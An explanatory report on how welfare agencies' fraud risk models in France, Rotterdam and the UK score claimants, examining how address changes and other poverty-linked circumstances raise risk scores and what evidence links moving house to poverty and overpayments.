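# How anomaly detectors learn to treat poverty-linked behaviour as suspicious

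## What benefit risk models do and the terms used to judge them

A benefit risk model is a statistical program that helps a welfare agency choose which claims its staff should check. It uses information the agency already holds about each claimant, such as income, household members and address history, to calculate a *risk score*, a number the agency can use to rank cases. France has used such models since 2010, the city of Rotterdam ran one from 2017 to 2021, and the United Kingdom applies one to requests for benefit advances. Critics object that ordinary consequences of poverty, such as moving house, can raise a claimant's score.

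In an invented example, a woman who receives housing support loses her flat in February when the landlord sells it. She stays in her sister's spare room for six months and finds a place of her own in August. She reports both moves on time, and every payment she receives is correct. The agency's model gives weight to recent address changes, and her file now has two within twelve months, so her score rises from 0.50 to 0.62 at the next monthly run. This moves her from about 5,000th to 1,500th on a list of 20,000 claims, and the local office has enough staff to check the top 2,000. In September she gets a letter asking for a year of bank statements, although nobody at the agency suspected her of anything.

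### From file to investigation

The process starts with claim data, which consists of what the claimant declared, what other public bodies sent, and what the agency's own staff entered. Analysts turn this data into variables, which often compress a history into one number. For example, La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024) points out that the variable *months in work over the past year, claimant and spouse* reduces 24 yes-or-no entries to a single figure. (La Quadrature du Net is a French digital-rights group, and the application opened a court case by 15 organisations against the French model.) "Number of addresses" similarly reduces a housing history to a count.

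The model then combines the variables into a score, usually between 0 and 1. CAF, the network of offices that pays family, housing and minimum-income benefits to 13.8 million French households, recalculates every household's score each month, according to its *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). A threshold then determines which cases are selected. It can be a fixed score or a cutoff on the ranked list, set by how many cases staff can handle. Rotterdam sent the top 10% for investigation.

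A person usually decides whether a score leads to a check. French investigators work from the ranked list but also use other information, and they can skip some high scorers to keep the driving route for home visits sensible. Ethics committee minutes from CAF (2025) record a legal concern that if the score in effect determines whom the investigators check, the process may count as an automated decision even though a person takes part. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) told Parliament in a written answer in October 2026 that it uses no artificial intelligence or machine-learning model "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026, *Social Security Benefits*). The word "directly" matters because the department does run a machine-learning model on requests for advances of Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, and staff decide what happens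 to the requests the model flags.

An investigator may find nothing, a debt, or money that the agency owes the claimant. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that obtained the French model's source code with the newspaper Le Monde, gives figures for these outcomes in *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*. Of the more than 700,000 investigations that the model started from 2019 on, 35% ended with the household repaying something and 17% with the agency owing the household.

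### Rules, trained models and anomaly detectors

Agencies pick out cases by three quite different methods, and people often use the same word for all of them.

*Hand-written rules* are conditions that staff set in advance. For example, a rule might send a claim for review if the tax office reports more income than the claimant declared. *Risky business*, by the UK charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), reports that a DWP unit called IRIS had more than 600 data-matching rules by March 2022, by the department's own count. A rule may be bad, but anyone who can get hold of it can read and dispute it.

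A *supervised model* is built from past cases whose outcomes the agency knows. A program searches them for characteristics that were more common among the cases that turned out wrong, and gives each characteristic a weight. If past movers had more recorded overpayments, the program can give weight to moving house without anyone deciding beforehand that it is a warning sign. The French and Rotterdam models are both supervised.

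*Anomaly detection* in the strict sense uses no data on outcomes. The program works out what most claims look like and scores each claim by how far it lies from that pattern. If only one claimant in fifty moves home twice in a year, two moves are unusual and raise the score, whether the cause was an eviction or a fraudulent tenancy. The people who chose the method assume that unusual claims are linked to overpayment, but nothing in the calculation establishes that link.

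Everyday use of the word "anomaly" blurs these distinctions. CAF uses *anomalie* for an inconsistency that its computer system or a caseworker has spotted, which is closer to a rule than to anything statistical. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, describes the tax authority's data-mining as a search for files that present an "anomaly". The distinction matters because a frequent mover can score high for two unrelated reasons. A supervised model gives the high score because of past cases and what the agency recorded about them, whereas an anomaly detector gives it because moving so often is rare, which better records of past cases would not change.

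### Overpayment, error and fraud

An *overpayment* is benefit paid beyond what the claimant was entitled to. It is *fraud* if the claimant got it by intentional deception and *error* if nobody intended it, whether the mistake was the claimant's or the agency's. *Une mère isolée et précaire fragilisée par un contrôle ciblé* (Geiger, Pénicaud and Sé, 2023) describes the real case of a separated mother in the south of France who had not declared about €1,500 that her siblings sent so that she could visit their dying father. She had not known that it counted as income. CAF added this and some other sums to her resources and demanded €2,864.

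Intent is hard to establish, and official statistics count overpayments as fraud without requiring a court ruling. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) defines an overpayment as fraud when the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information or failed to report a change, could reasonably have been expected to understand the effect, and there is evidence "or a suspicion of fraudulent intent". On that definition, fraud came to £6.8 billion in 2025–26, while claimant error came to £2.0 billion and official error to £1.1 billion. The boundaries between these categories are open to dispute. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, objects in its *Report on Accounts* (2026) that DWP blames claimants for failing to declare other benefits that the department's own records already show.

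Spencer and Greenwood give a fraud rate of 2.2%, down from a peak of 3.0% in the year to March 2022. This is a share of spending, not of claimants, and it is a poor guide to how common mistakes are. DWP estimates that 21 in every 100 Universal Credit claims are overpaid, whatever the reason.

Which of these things a model is built to detect depends on its *target*, the recorded outcome that its designers train it to predict. CAF's target is an overpayment totalling at least €600 and lasting at least six months, whether intentional or not. This definition supports CAF and the campaigners suing it, who both say the model does not try to predict who is committing fraud. Lighthouse Reports describes it as an attempt to do so.

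A *specification error* is a fault in what designers told a model to predict, from which variables or on which cases. One kind is a mismatch between what an agency wants to find and what its model predicts. For example, an agency might train a model on all overpayments, including those caused by its own clerks' mistakes, and then call the people at the top of the list suspected fraudsters. This is an error even if the code has no bugs and does exactly what its designers asked.

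Specification errors also come from the variables. *Deprivation* means a lack of the money, secure housing or other resources that a society treats as basic. A benefit file may not record deprivation directly, but other entries can indicate it. A variable that can stand in for another characteristic in this way is a *proxy*. The number of address changes is a proxy for deprivation to the extent that deprived households move more often than others.

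### Odds, weights and trees

In published models, the effect of a characteristic is usually given as an *odds ratio*, which is easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio is the factor by which a characteristic multiplies those odds.

CAF's *Modèle DMDE 2018* shows that, in the sample behind the French model of 2018, 18.7% of lone-parent families had an overpayment large and long enough to count as the target, against 6.6% of couples with children. The odds are 18.7 ÷ 81.3 = 0.230 for lone parents and 6.6 ÷ 93.4 = 0.071 for couples, so the crude odds ratio is about 3.3. The model's own odds ratio is 1.7. This ratio is *adjusted*, meaning that it compares lone parents with couples who are alike on the model's other variables, such as earnings and benefits received. Much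 of the crude gap is therefore linked to differences in those other variables. Lone parents' scores still reflect the whole gap, partly through the lone-parent variable and partly through the others.

According to the note under CAF's table, an odds ratio of 1.6 means that an overpayment is 1.6 times as probable. This is roughly right for rare outcomes but overstates the increase for common ones. An odds ratio of 1.6 raises a 6.6% chance to 10.2%, which is about 1.5 times as high, but it raises a 50% chance to 62%, which is less than 1.25 times as high.

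*Logistic regression*, the method behind the French models, combines odds ratios into a single score. Each characteristic has a weight, which is the logarithm of its adjusted odds ratio. A ratio of 1.6 gives a weight of 0.47, and a ratio below 1 gives a negative weight. The program adds a claimant's weights to a fixed starting value, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the sum to a score between 0 and 1. A sum of zero gives a score of 0.5. The woman with two moves started at that score, and the 0.47 added for her moves raised it to 0.62. The same weight would raise the score of a claimant whose sum was −3, perhaps because of a high and steady income, only from 0.05 to 0.07, which is still too far below the threshold to lead to a check.

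A risk score may overstate the probability of an overpayment. Lighthouse Reports found that 89% of the people flagged in France had scores of 0.6 or higher. If those scores were literal probabilities, more than half of the checks should have found a large overpayment, but only 35% led to any repayment. Either investigators missed many overpayments or the scores were too high. The ranking works the same in both cases, but an official who sees "0.62" beside a name may read it as a 62% chance of an overpayment.

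A *decision tree* produces a score through a series of questions instead of a sum, such as whether a claimant is under 30 and, if so, whether she has lived at her address for less than a year. Each answer leads to another question or to a final value. A single tree is crude, so designers combine many. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* explains that Rotterdam's model had 500 trees, each with up to nine questions and each built to correct the mistakes of the trees before it. In such a model, the effect of one factor can depend on others. Two moves, for example, might add a lot to a young lodger's score and nothing to a retired homeowner's. No single odds ratio can therefore describe the effect of moving, and an outsider has to run the model on test cases to measure it.

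### Why most flags can be wrong

A *false positive* is a case that the model flags even though it lacks what the model is meant to detect. When the target is rare, even a good test produces many false positives. If 2% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, a test that catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 10% of the other claims will flag 160 fraudulent claims and 980 legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
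|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest claims | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 people flagged, 980 are innocent, about six for every guilty one. This happens even though the test is not especially bad, because there are 49 times as many honest claims as fraudulent ones. A small error rate among the honest claims therefore produces more flags than a high success rate among the fraudulent ones.

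The same test can be applied to a different target. In CAF's random audit samples from 2022 and 2023, 18% of files had an overpayment that met the model's target. At that rate, 10,000 files would include 1,800 such cases. The test would flag 1,440 of them and 820 other files, so nearly two in three flags would be correct. But a correct flag would only identify an overpayment, and most overpayments need not be fraud. CAF's staff classed 7% of the model-led checks they made in 2024 as fraud. A flag can therefore be correct by the model's target but a false positive for anyone who believes the model detects fraud.

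### The case for targeted checks

Agencies have a serious argument for using these models, because they help staff find more fraud for the same work. In the same table, 160 of the 1,140 claims the test flagged were fraudulent. If staff had picked 1,140 claims at random, they would have expected to find about 23 frauds. Staff are also scarce, and CAF has only about 700 investigators who can make home visits for its 13.8 million households.

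Benefit fraud and error involve a lot of public money, and because of them the National Audit Office has declined to give DWP's accounts a clean opinion for 38 years running. It points to organised crime as well as individuals, and says the system's complexity also causes genuine mistakes. Leaving those mistakes uncorrected harms claimants too, because an unnoticed overpayment keeps growing. CAF estimates that 60% of overpayments are still uncorrected after two years. Even La Quadrature du Net, which wants the French model scrapped, says in *CAF* that repayment demands are hardest on people in financial difficulty when the error has run for a long time.

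Targeting is also meant to spare people from checks. CAF's model led to 166,000 checks in 2024, about one for every 83 households. Critics seldom mention the agency's claim that households with no income are checked less often under the model than they would be under random selection, because people with nothing to declare have less to get wrong.

How much a model adds in practice is less certain. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's own fairness assessment, calls the department's advances model "reasonable and proportionate". Yet the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff rejected, according to a letter from the department's top official to MPs, quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The National Audit Office had put the potential losses at £100 million a year. In France, La Quadrature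 du Net calculates from official figures that the model prompted 69% of home checks in 2021, but that these brought in only 49% of the money home checks recovered. In 2019, home checks prompted by the model found an overpayment 60.2% of the time, against 55% for home checks in general.

Those French comparisons are a little unfair to the model, because many of the other checks began with a tip-off or a visible inconsistency, and most files offer neither. A fairer comparison would be with a method that any office could apply to every file. CAF says it will compare its 2026 model with choosing claims at random and with choosing the households that receive the most money.

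## Who moves house, how often and why

Researchers call how often people change their home address *residential mobility*. In raw figures, people on low incomes move more often than people on high incomes, by a wide margin in the United States and a narrower one in France. Age and renting account for much of that gap, and among some groups of tenants it disappears or reverses. Poor tenants also make more unwanted moves, which a count of addresses cannot distinguish from other moves.

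### Income, age and tenure

Most people don't move house in any given year. GlobeSt.com, a property news site, calculated in *Household Mobility Reaches Record Low in 2024* (2025) that 11.8% of Americans moved in 2024, down from 15.4% in 2010. Insee (2023), France's national statistics institute, puts the French figure at 10.1% for 2021. Both rates count people rather than moves. Someone who lived at four addresses in a year counts once, so official statistics show little about very frequent movers.

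*Guest Editor's Introduction* (Guy, 2012) gives the clearest breakdown of moving rates by income, based on a large US government household survey. It covers each fifth of the income scale from 1998 to 2011, and in every year the rate fell at each step up the scale. In 2011, 17.5% of the poorest fifth moved, against 10.4% of the middle fifth and 7.2% of the richest. The poorest fifth therefore made up about 30% of that year's movers, compared with 20% of the population. Knowing that someone moved gives some information about their income, but most movers were not in the poorest fifth.

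Some newer local figures are higher. The University of South Florida's *2026 E-Insights Report* (2026) found that in Austin, San Antonio, Orlando and two other metropolitan areas, more than 23% of residents below the poverty line moved in 2024. These areas had the highest rates in its comparison.

A large part of the income gap comes from *tenure*, meaning whether a household owns or rents its home. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Overall Mover Rate Remains at an All-time Low* (2017) gives a rate of 21.7% for renters and 5.5% for owners, and poor households are much less likely to own. Suppose income affected moving only through tenure, and 70% of poor households and 20% of rich ones rented (both shares are invented). Then 16.8% of the poor and 8.7% of the rich would move each year, so tenure alone would explain most of a gap as large as Guy's.

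Age has a similar effect, because young adults tend to earn less and move more. Bruen and Hecker found in *Impact of New Development on Renter Mobility in a Changing Housing Market* that 38.0% of US renters aged 18 to 24 had moved in the year before the 2024 census survey, compared with 7.8% of those aged 65 or over.

In a French national survey of living conditions, Insee found that 22% of people on modest incomes moved between 2014 and 2017, compared with 14% of well-off people, who were older and more often owned their homes. After adjusting for age, housing tenure and similar characteristics, Insee found that well-off households were slightly more likely to move than those on modest incomes.

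The raw gap is still real. Many people rent because they cannot afford to buy, so holding tenure fixed removes one of the ways poverty leads to moving. Whether the raw or the adjusted gap matters for a risk model depends on the model's other variables. If the model has no data on age or tenure, a weight on recent moves falls on the poor, the young and renters together. If it includes both, the weight mostly separates people of similar age and tenure, among whom the French survey found that moving varied little with income.

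### The U-shape in French social housing

Social housing allows a comparison among people who all rent. The Banque des Territoires' *La mobilité résidentielle des locataires du parc social* (2016), from a French public lender to social landlords, uses a 2013 survey of 33,000 homes of all kinds. It divides the social tenants by income and counts those who moved between 2009 and 2013. (One sentence in the study gives the period as 2008 to 2009, but its tables cover the four years.)

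| Income tenth | Moved, 2009–2013 | Adjusted difference from the 5th and 6th tenths, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 23% | +2 |
| 2nd | 20% | +6 |
| 3rd | 21% | +1 |
| 4th | 17% | −3 |
| 5th and 6th | 21% | 0 |
| 7th | 17% | −3 |
| 8th | 25% | +2 |
| 9th | 31% | +10 |
| Richest | 25% | +12 |

The study describes a U-shape, with the poorest and richest tenants moving most. Smoothing makes the U look neater than it is in the study's chart, where the curve climbs to nearly 30% in the richest tenth. The unsmoothed figure is 25%. The pattern remains after adjusting for age, family events and employment, but the richest tenants are much more likely to move than the poorest. The survey recorded incomes in 2013, after the moves, so some of the richest tenants may have become better off as they moved.

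Tenants in the middle have reason to stay because they cannot count on getting another social home and cannot afford to buy or rent privately. The poorest and richest movers both end up with a new address on file, but 80% of the poorest went to another social home, while 57% of the richest bought a property.

Age and family events mattered more than income. After adjustment, tenants under 30 were 24 percentage points more likely to have moved than those in their forties, and a couple's separation added 33 points. The largest income effect, at the top of the income range, was 12 points.

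### Is a move a better sign of poverty among claimants?

The evidence suggests that the link between poverty and moving house is often weaker among renters or benefit claimants than in the general population. Much of the difference in how often poor and rich people move comes from the contrast between poor renters and rich owners, which disappears when only renters or claimants are studied. This often outweighs an effect in the other direction. Many movers in the general population are prosperous people who are buying a house or starting a new job, and claimants make fewer such moves, so hardship should lie behind more of theirs.

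Among US renters as a whole, the income gap slightly reverses, with movers tending to have higher incomes than those who stay. Bruen and Hecker, who work for a trade body of apartment owners, found that renters who stayed put in 2024 had a median income of $54,570, compared with $56,625 for those who moved within their state and $68,052 for those who moved to another state. Zillow, a property company, found the same tendency among working-age renters in 2013 data. In its *More Money, More Choices*, 49% of the top third by income had been in their home for less than two years, against 45% of the bottom third.

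One explanation is that hardship can also keep people where they are. Bertaux, Boussad and Sagot observe that in the Paris region, unemployment, falling incomes and uncertainty tend to make households put off moving until times improve. Nationally, too, people tended to move less when unemployment was high. Banque des Territoires (2018) calculated a correlation of −0.52 between mobility and the unemployment rate in France from 1980 to 2013.

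The most relevant test uses CAF's own files. Caenen, Couleaud and colleagues (2015), in *Près de 60 % des allocataires franciliens à bas revenus*, compared the addresses of claimants in the Paris region in November 2012 and November 2013. They defined low income as less than €1,021 a month for a single person, adjusted for household size, and excluded students without children. Of 604,400 low-income claimant households, 13.2% had moved, against 10.5% of all claimants. Just under a third of claimants were on low incomes, so the rate for the others must have been about 9%, and about 40% of the claimants who moved must have been on low incomes.

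A move is therefore some evidence of poverty among claimants, but hardly stronger evidence than in the general population. It was weaker evidence in Seine-et-Marne, on the eastern edge of the region, where Caenen and colleagues give a moving rate of 15.7% for low-income claimants and CAF's *La mobilité résidentielle des allocataires seine-et-marnais* gives 13.2% for all claimants over the same twelve months.

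The link between low income and moving can nearly disappear where most people are poor. Insee followed residents of "priority neighbourhoods", which the French state selects for their low incomes, from 2011 to 2020. Among those living on less than €12,000 a year, 55% moved at least once, compared with 54% of those on €22,000 to €27,000. In the surrounding districts, the figures for the same income groups were 54% and 45%.

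Claimants who move are more likely to be poor than movers in general, but only because claimants are more likely to be poor to begin with. In the Paris region, 28.6% of people covered by CAF benefits were on low incomes, compared with 15.9% of all residents (Guibard, 2019, *Mobiliser des données de gestion administrative localisées (CAF)*). An agency has that information before it looks at anyone's address.

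Among low-income claimants, moving is a much better sign of private renting than of poverty. Caenen and colleagues found that 19% of claimants who received help with private rent had moved, compared with 4% of those who received help with rent in social housing. They also found that, with other characteristics held equal, claimants under 35 were about twice as likely to move as those aged 35 to 49, and those over 50 were half as likely.

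Social tenants' low rate of moving also means that a stable address is no evidence that someone is well off. According to Observatoire des territoires (2026), about 61% of French social tenants have incomes low enough to qualify for the cheapest class of social home, compared with only 25% of all households. Barely one application for social housing in ten now succeeds, so tenants have a strong reason to keep their homes. A model that scores people on address changes would therefore tend to pass over many of the poorest claimants and flag young people in private flats.

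These comparisons come from France and the United States. They may not hold for Rotterdam or the UK, because how a country allocates its cheap housing affects who can afford to move and who is willing to risk it.

### Moves that people did not choose

A *forced move* is one the household did not choose, such as a move after an eviction, a building condemnation or a rent rise it could not afford. Surveys easily miss these moves because tenants often have a narrow idea of what an eviction is. *Forced Displacement From Rental Housing* (Desmond and Shollenberger, 2015) describes a couple, Rose and Tim, who had to leave their mobile home after Tim hurt his back at work. Although their names appear in the eviction court's records, Rose insisted that they had not been evicted, because no sheriff had come to change the locks.

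Desmond and Shollenberger designed a survey to avoid this problem. From 2009 to 2011, interviewers visited 1,086 private tenants in the US city of Milwaukee, with a response rate of 83%. Each tenant used a calendar to reconstruct two years of addresses. For every move, the interviewer asked a list of questions, such as whether the landlord had told the tenant to leave and whether the tenant had missed a rent payment and expected an eviction.

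In those two years, 13% of tenants had gone through a forced move. The rate was 9% for white tenants, 12% for Black tenants and 23% for Hispanic tenants. Informal evictions, which never reached a court, made up 48% of the forced moves, and formal evictions made up 24%. Most of the rest followed foreclosures on landlords, which were common after the 2008 housing crash. Without foreclosures, the overall rate would have been 10%.

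The researchers defined forced moves strictly. They counted moves prompted by rent rises as "responsive" instead, along with moves away from domestic violence, disrepair and dangerous neighbourhoods. Even so, among tenants who had moved in the previous year, they classed 10.8% of the latest moves as forced, compared with the 2.1% to 5.5% implied by the government's American Housing Survey.

Of the 580 Milwaukee tenants who had moved, only 14% had been forced out of their last home, so an agency that treated every change of address as a sign of crisis would usually be wrong.

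But one forced move can lead to others. A second paper from the Milwaukee survey, *Forced relocation and residential instability among urban renters* (2015), finds that poorer tenants moved more often because they faced more forced moves. It also finds that people who lost a home this way often had to accept substandard housing and soon moved again. In the invented example, the woman who lost her flat and stayed with her sister chose her second move, so it can look voluntary on file. But she would not have needed it if the landlord had not sold the flat.

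The Milwaukee result seems to contradict the national figures, in which renters who moved had slightly higher incomes than those who stayed. Both may be correct, because the national figures compare medians, and a small group of very poor people who move repeatedly may barely affect the median. Milwaukee in the years after the crash may also have been unusual.

In *Why Poor Families Move (And Where They Go)*, DeLuca, Wood and Rosenblatt (2019) use the term *reactive mobility* for moves that families make in response to events instead of planning them. An earlier version of the study, by DeLuca, Rosenblatt and Wood, drew on interviews with families in Mobile, Alabama, and in Baltimore. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Factors Influencing Housing Decisions Among Low-Income Families* summarises related research by DeLuca and Jang-Trettien, who found that unexpected moves were far more common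 than planned ones. This is compatible with the 14% in Milwaukee, because a family can leave unexpectedly without anyone ordering it out. When poor families move, it often seems to be their own decision, but one made with few alternatives.

Forced moves were more likely among renters who were older, had children or had less education, according to a study of the 2013 American Housing Survey summarised by the US housing coalition NLIHC in *Renters with Children, Older Households, Households with Less Education* (2021). Most kinds of moving, by contrast, decline with age. Two address changes at 55 may therefore be a stronger sign of trouble than two at 22, although a plain count of moves doesn't distinguish them.

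In France, courts order about 150,000 people a year out of their homes, according to Observatoire des territoires, and unpaid rent is the cause in more than 95% of cases. Police carried out 24,556 evictions in 2024, the highest number on record and about 40% more than in 2019.

### Short and long moves

Distance helps separate moves for work from moves under pressure. An Insee survey found that half of the French households that moved in the years before 2002 went less than five kilometres, and that the longest moves tended to follow job transfers. Bruen and Hecker found a similar split among US renters in 2024. Of those who moved to another state, 39.4% gave a work-related reason, compared with 6.8% of those who moved within the same state. In-state movers more often wanted a better home or neighbourhood (21.8%) or cheaper housing (11.0%).

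People who move under pressure often stay nearby. A research review in *Housing after redevelopment* reports that tenants who had to leave London council estates moved only short distances. But a short move does not prove hardship, since most people who want a bigger flat also look nearby. People on low incomes also make long moves. Terryberry (2023), in *Congress Should Restore Program Integrity to Food Stamps*, calculated from census data that nearly one in four Americans who changed state in 2021 had an income below 150% of the poverty line. Her employer campaigns for stricter welfare rules, and she argues that claimants should have to report a move to another state within ten days.

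### Shelters, hostels and borrowed addresses

The most unstable housing is the hardest to count. Even the Milwaukee interviewers, who asked about shelters and other people's homes, recorded only places where a tenant had stayed for at least a month. Because they interviewed people in rented homes, they also missed nearly everyone who was homeless at the time.

The Observatoire des territoires estimates that at least 350,000 people in France had no home of their own in 2025. Most were in state-funded accommodation. Many people without a home of their own claim benefits. Caenen and colleagues found that, among recipients of France's minimum-income benefit, about half of those who moved had lived in a hostel during the year, as had four in ten of those who did not move.

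Homeless people may have to keep moving even when they have nowhere to go. *Involuntary displacement and self-reported health* reports that 238 of 397 homeless people surveyed in Denver, Colorado, in 2018 and 2019 had been displaced at least once.

People without a stable home can have many addresses on file, or few even if they move often. In France, they can register a postal address at a charity or public office. Fondation pour le Logement (2025), a French housing charity, counts 242,330 people with such an address in the Paris region at the end of 2023, and 63,200 refused requests, partly because the service was full. A person who registers this way might sleep in five hotels in a year and have only one address on file, while someone who stays with five friends and gives each friend's address might have five.

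### Shared homes and irregular earnings

People *double up* when they share a home with relatives or friends because they cannot afford their own. Daniel McCue, a housing researcher at Harvard, said in Affordable Housing Finance's *Housing Market Squeezed as Demand Slows and Affordability Worsens* (2026) that many young adults were doubling up. This can add moves, as it did for the woman who stayed with her sister, but it can also prevent them. Insee's *Habiter en Île-de-France* gives leaving the parental home as a common reason for young people to move, so a 25-year-old who cannot afford to leave may have the same address she had as a child. If her records showed any sign of her poverty, it would be that her household contains several adults.

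Low earners also change jobs more often, which makes their income less regular. In Zillow's US figures, the median time in the current job was 4.7 years for the bottom third of earners and 10.8 years for the top third. Age also complicates this comparison, since a 24-year-old cannot have held a job for ten years. Job loss and moving overlap less than one might expect. In Milwaukee, 19% of tenants whose latest move was forced had recently lost a job, compared with 16% of other movers.

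## How a change of address becomes a number in a risk model

Benefit agencies learn about a move from the claimant's report and from its consequences, such as returned mail. A single move can alter several entries in a file, and a model can give weight to each of them. In the French model of 2018, a change of address in the previous 13 months carried slightly less weight than an address more than four years old, even though claimants with a recent change had large overpayments more often than settled claimants did. Other entries added the extra risk to the score.

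### What one move leaves on file

Suppose the woman in the invented example lives in France. In February she tells CAF that she has left her flat. A caseworker enters the new address and the date, removes the rent and changes her housing type from an unfurnished let to free accommodation. They also ask who else lives there, since some benefits depend on the household. A letter from CAF later comes back because her name is not on her sister's letterbox. In August, most of these entries change again.

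Such a history could show up in many of the variables that CAF listed for its 2018 model. These include the months since the last recorded address change, the type of housing, the number of undelivered letters and the share of low-income claimants in the area. The list also includes counts of *file events* (entries that made staff or the computer reprocess the file) and, separately, of suspensions. CAF suspends a file when it lacks the precise information needed for an update, or when the situation does not fit the rules. Other variables cover new bank details, paper documents and payments that CAF had to cancel or send again.

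A move to another *département*, one of about a hundred French administrative areas, also changes which office handles a household's file. The old office transfers the file and the new one issues a new claimant number, according to a ministerial answer from the 2010s published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of France's parliament. The minister listed these transfers among the events that complicate administration, although an electronic procedure had shortened them.

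The model has only counts of entries such as returned letters and suspensions, but the same kind of entry can have quite different causes. A returned letter may mean that the claimant has left without telling anyone, or only that a letterbox has no name on it. A suspension may follow a late reply from the claimant or a slow one from a landlord.

The address variable probably covers more than moves. Its categories include every file in the sample, even those of people who have not moved since they first claimed. For these people, CAF must count from some other date, presumably when it opened the file. Many of the apparent movers may therefore be new claimants, which would explain why 27.4% of files had a "change of address" within the previous 13 months, although Caenen and colleagues found that only 10.5% of claimants in the Paris region moved in a year.

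### Two routes from a move to an overpayment

A move can cause an overpayment directly, because entitlement often depends on rent, household and location. If the woman received €300 a month towards her rent and nobody updated her file when she went to stay with her sister, she would be overpaid by €1,800 after six months, which is large and long enough to meet CAF's target. If she reported the move after three weeks and CAF acted at once, there would be at most one wrong payment. The agency could also make the mistake, for example if the old office kept paying after a transfer. If she moved to a more expensive flat, an underpayment would be more likely, and the target excludes those.

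Complicated rules make such mistakes more likely. A report from the Assemblée nationale calls the latest reform of French housing benefit a "machine for creating complexity". CAF now has to use three measures of income, each covering a different period, instead of one. As a result, CAF relies more on claimants' own declarations, and the report says this has increased overpayments.

CAF gives a clear example of the direct route. A student confirms that she will keep her term-time home over the summer, but leaves it and goes on receiving housing benefit. In the 2018 model, the confirmation that she was not moving raised the risk score, with an odds ratio of 2.5, one of the highest in the table.

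Moves and overpayments can also go together because poverty causes both. In *Des chiffres et des droits* (2018), a study of CAF's checks, the French social scientists Dubois, Paris and Weill observe that frequent changes of circumstances are typical of people in insecure situations. In later work that La Quadrature du Net quotes to the court, Dubois contrasts family allowances, which require an income declaration once a year, with the minimum-income benefit, which has many conditions and requires a declaration every three months. People on the minimum-income benefit have far more chances to make a mistake, whether or not they move.

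CAF's figures fit this account. Among claimants who had received the minimum-income benefit for at least 13 of the previous 18 months, 26.1% had an overpayment that met the target, compared with 6.6% of those who had not received it at all. The rate was 26.7% for claimants whose income varied as they moved in and out of work, and 9.6% for those whose income was stable.

The two paths look like this:

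- *Direct:* a move changes the rent, household or area, which changes the entitlement. Nobody corrects the payment, and an overpayment builds up.
- *Shared cause:* a low and irregular income leads to a move. Separately, it leads to a claim with many conditions and frequent declarations, and a mistake in those declarations leads to an overpayment.

On both paths, movers are more likely to have an overpayment, so an agency that cares only about its success rate might accept either as a reason to use the variable. The direct path is a much better reason, because staff can check whether the payment changed when the rent did, and might be able to do so with one question to the claimant. On the shared-cause path, the move mostly repeats what the file already contains about income and benefits. The move is also a less dependable predictor on this path, since a change in the housing market can affect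 who moves without affecting who makes mistakes.

Past overpayments could show which path matters more. If moves cause the errors, most overpayments should involve benefits that depend on housing or household, and the errors should start around the date of the move. CAF's table lists neither the benefit nor the date the error started.

CAF later adopted a test much like this one, keeping a sensitive variable only if benefit rules could explain its link to overpayments. It dropped address information from its 2026 model because it saw no such rule. This is strange because housing benefit depends on rent, and in the same document CAF partly attributes the higher risk in households with student children to frequent changes of home.

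### Moves that nobody reports

An unreported move can also lead to wrong payments. Terryberry, of the Foundation for Government Accountability, argues that this is a serious problem in the American food stamp programme, which states run with federal money. Most states use "simplified reporting", under which a household generally has to report a change only when its income rises above the federal limit. A state may therefore keep paying someone who left long ago, and a second state may start paying the same person.

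Her evidence comes mainly from state audits. In Utah, auditors questioned more than 600 recipients who had shopped only outside the state for at least six months, at a cost of nearly $1.4 million, and judged that 455 probably lived elsewhere. Pennsylvania closed the accounts of 15,000 families with heavy out-of-state use and estimated that this saved $22 million. When five southern states compared their lists of recipients, the number of people enrolled in more than one state fell by 46% within a year.

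The comparison of lists is the most convincing evidence, because nobody is entitled to the same benefit from two states at once. The spending figures are weaker evidence, because recipients may legally shop in another state, and about two-thirds of the nearly $2 billion they spent out of state in 2017 went to shops in neighbouring states. Pennsylvania's saving does not show that the families had lost their entitlement, since closing an account saves money whether or not they had. A move also does not necessarily cost the public more, because the federal government pays for the food wherever the recipient lives. A poor household that moves and keeps one card may still be getting roughly what it is due, but from the wrong state. The counts cannot show how common the problem is without the total number of recipients in Utah or Pennsylvania.

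Unreported moves are a real integrity problem of uncertain size, but they do little to justify a variable that counts recorded address changes. Someone who hides a move keeps an old, stable address on file. People with recent changes on file either reported them or had their moves discovered by the agency in some other way. The American states found their cases by looking at where people shopped and by comparing lists, and neither method requires treating a reported move as a warning sign.

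### From counting addresses to counting months

CAF's first national models, in use from 2010, treated housing as a separate source of risk. According to Dubois and colleagues, statisticians built separate models for income, family, housing and work, plus a general one. The training data let them model overpayments set off by a change in one of these areas, which is the direct route from a change of address to a risk score. Each claimant's final score was the highest of the five scores, so a high housing score could put someone near the top of the list even if the other four were low.

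Lighthouse Reports found in the source code that the model used from 2014 to 2020 included the number of addresses where a claimant had lived. La Quadrature du Net lists frequent changes of address among the variables that raised scores most in the 2010 and 2014 models, but gives no odds ratio for this variable.

For the 2018 model, analysts searched 4,360 variables and kept 41. These include the number of months since the last recorded change of address instead of a count of addresses. Someone who has moved four times in a year and someone who has moved once get the same value if their latest moves were in the same month. A count would include both moves by the woman in the example, but the 2018 model would use only the one in August.

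Outsiders could not examine this choice while the model was in use. According to its *Mémoire en observations* (2026), La Quadrature du Net asked for the 2018 version on 28 January 2026, after CAF had replaced it, and was still waiting when it filed the document.

### What the 2018 table contains

CAF's table divides files into four groups by months since the last address change. For each group, it gives the share of the sample, the percentage with an overpayment that met the target, and the adjusted odds ratio. The last two columns below are calculated by division.

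| Months since address change | Share of files | Met the target | Crude odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio | Crude, against 51 or more | Adjusted, against 51 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
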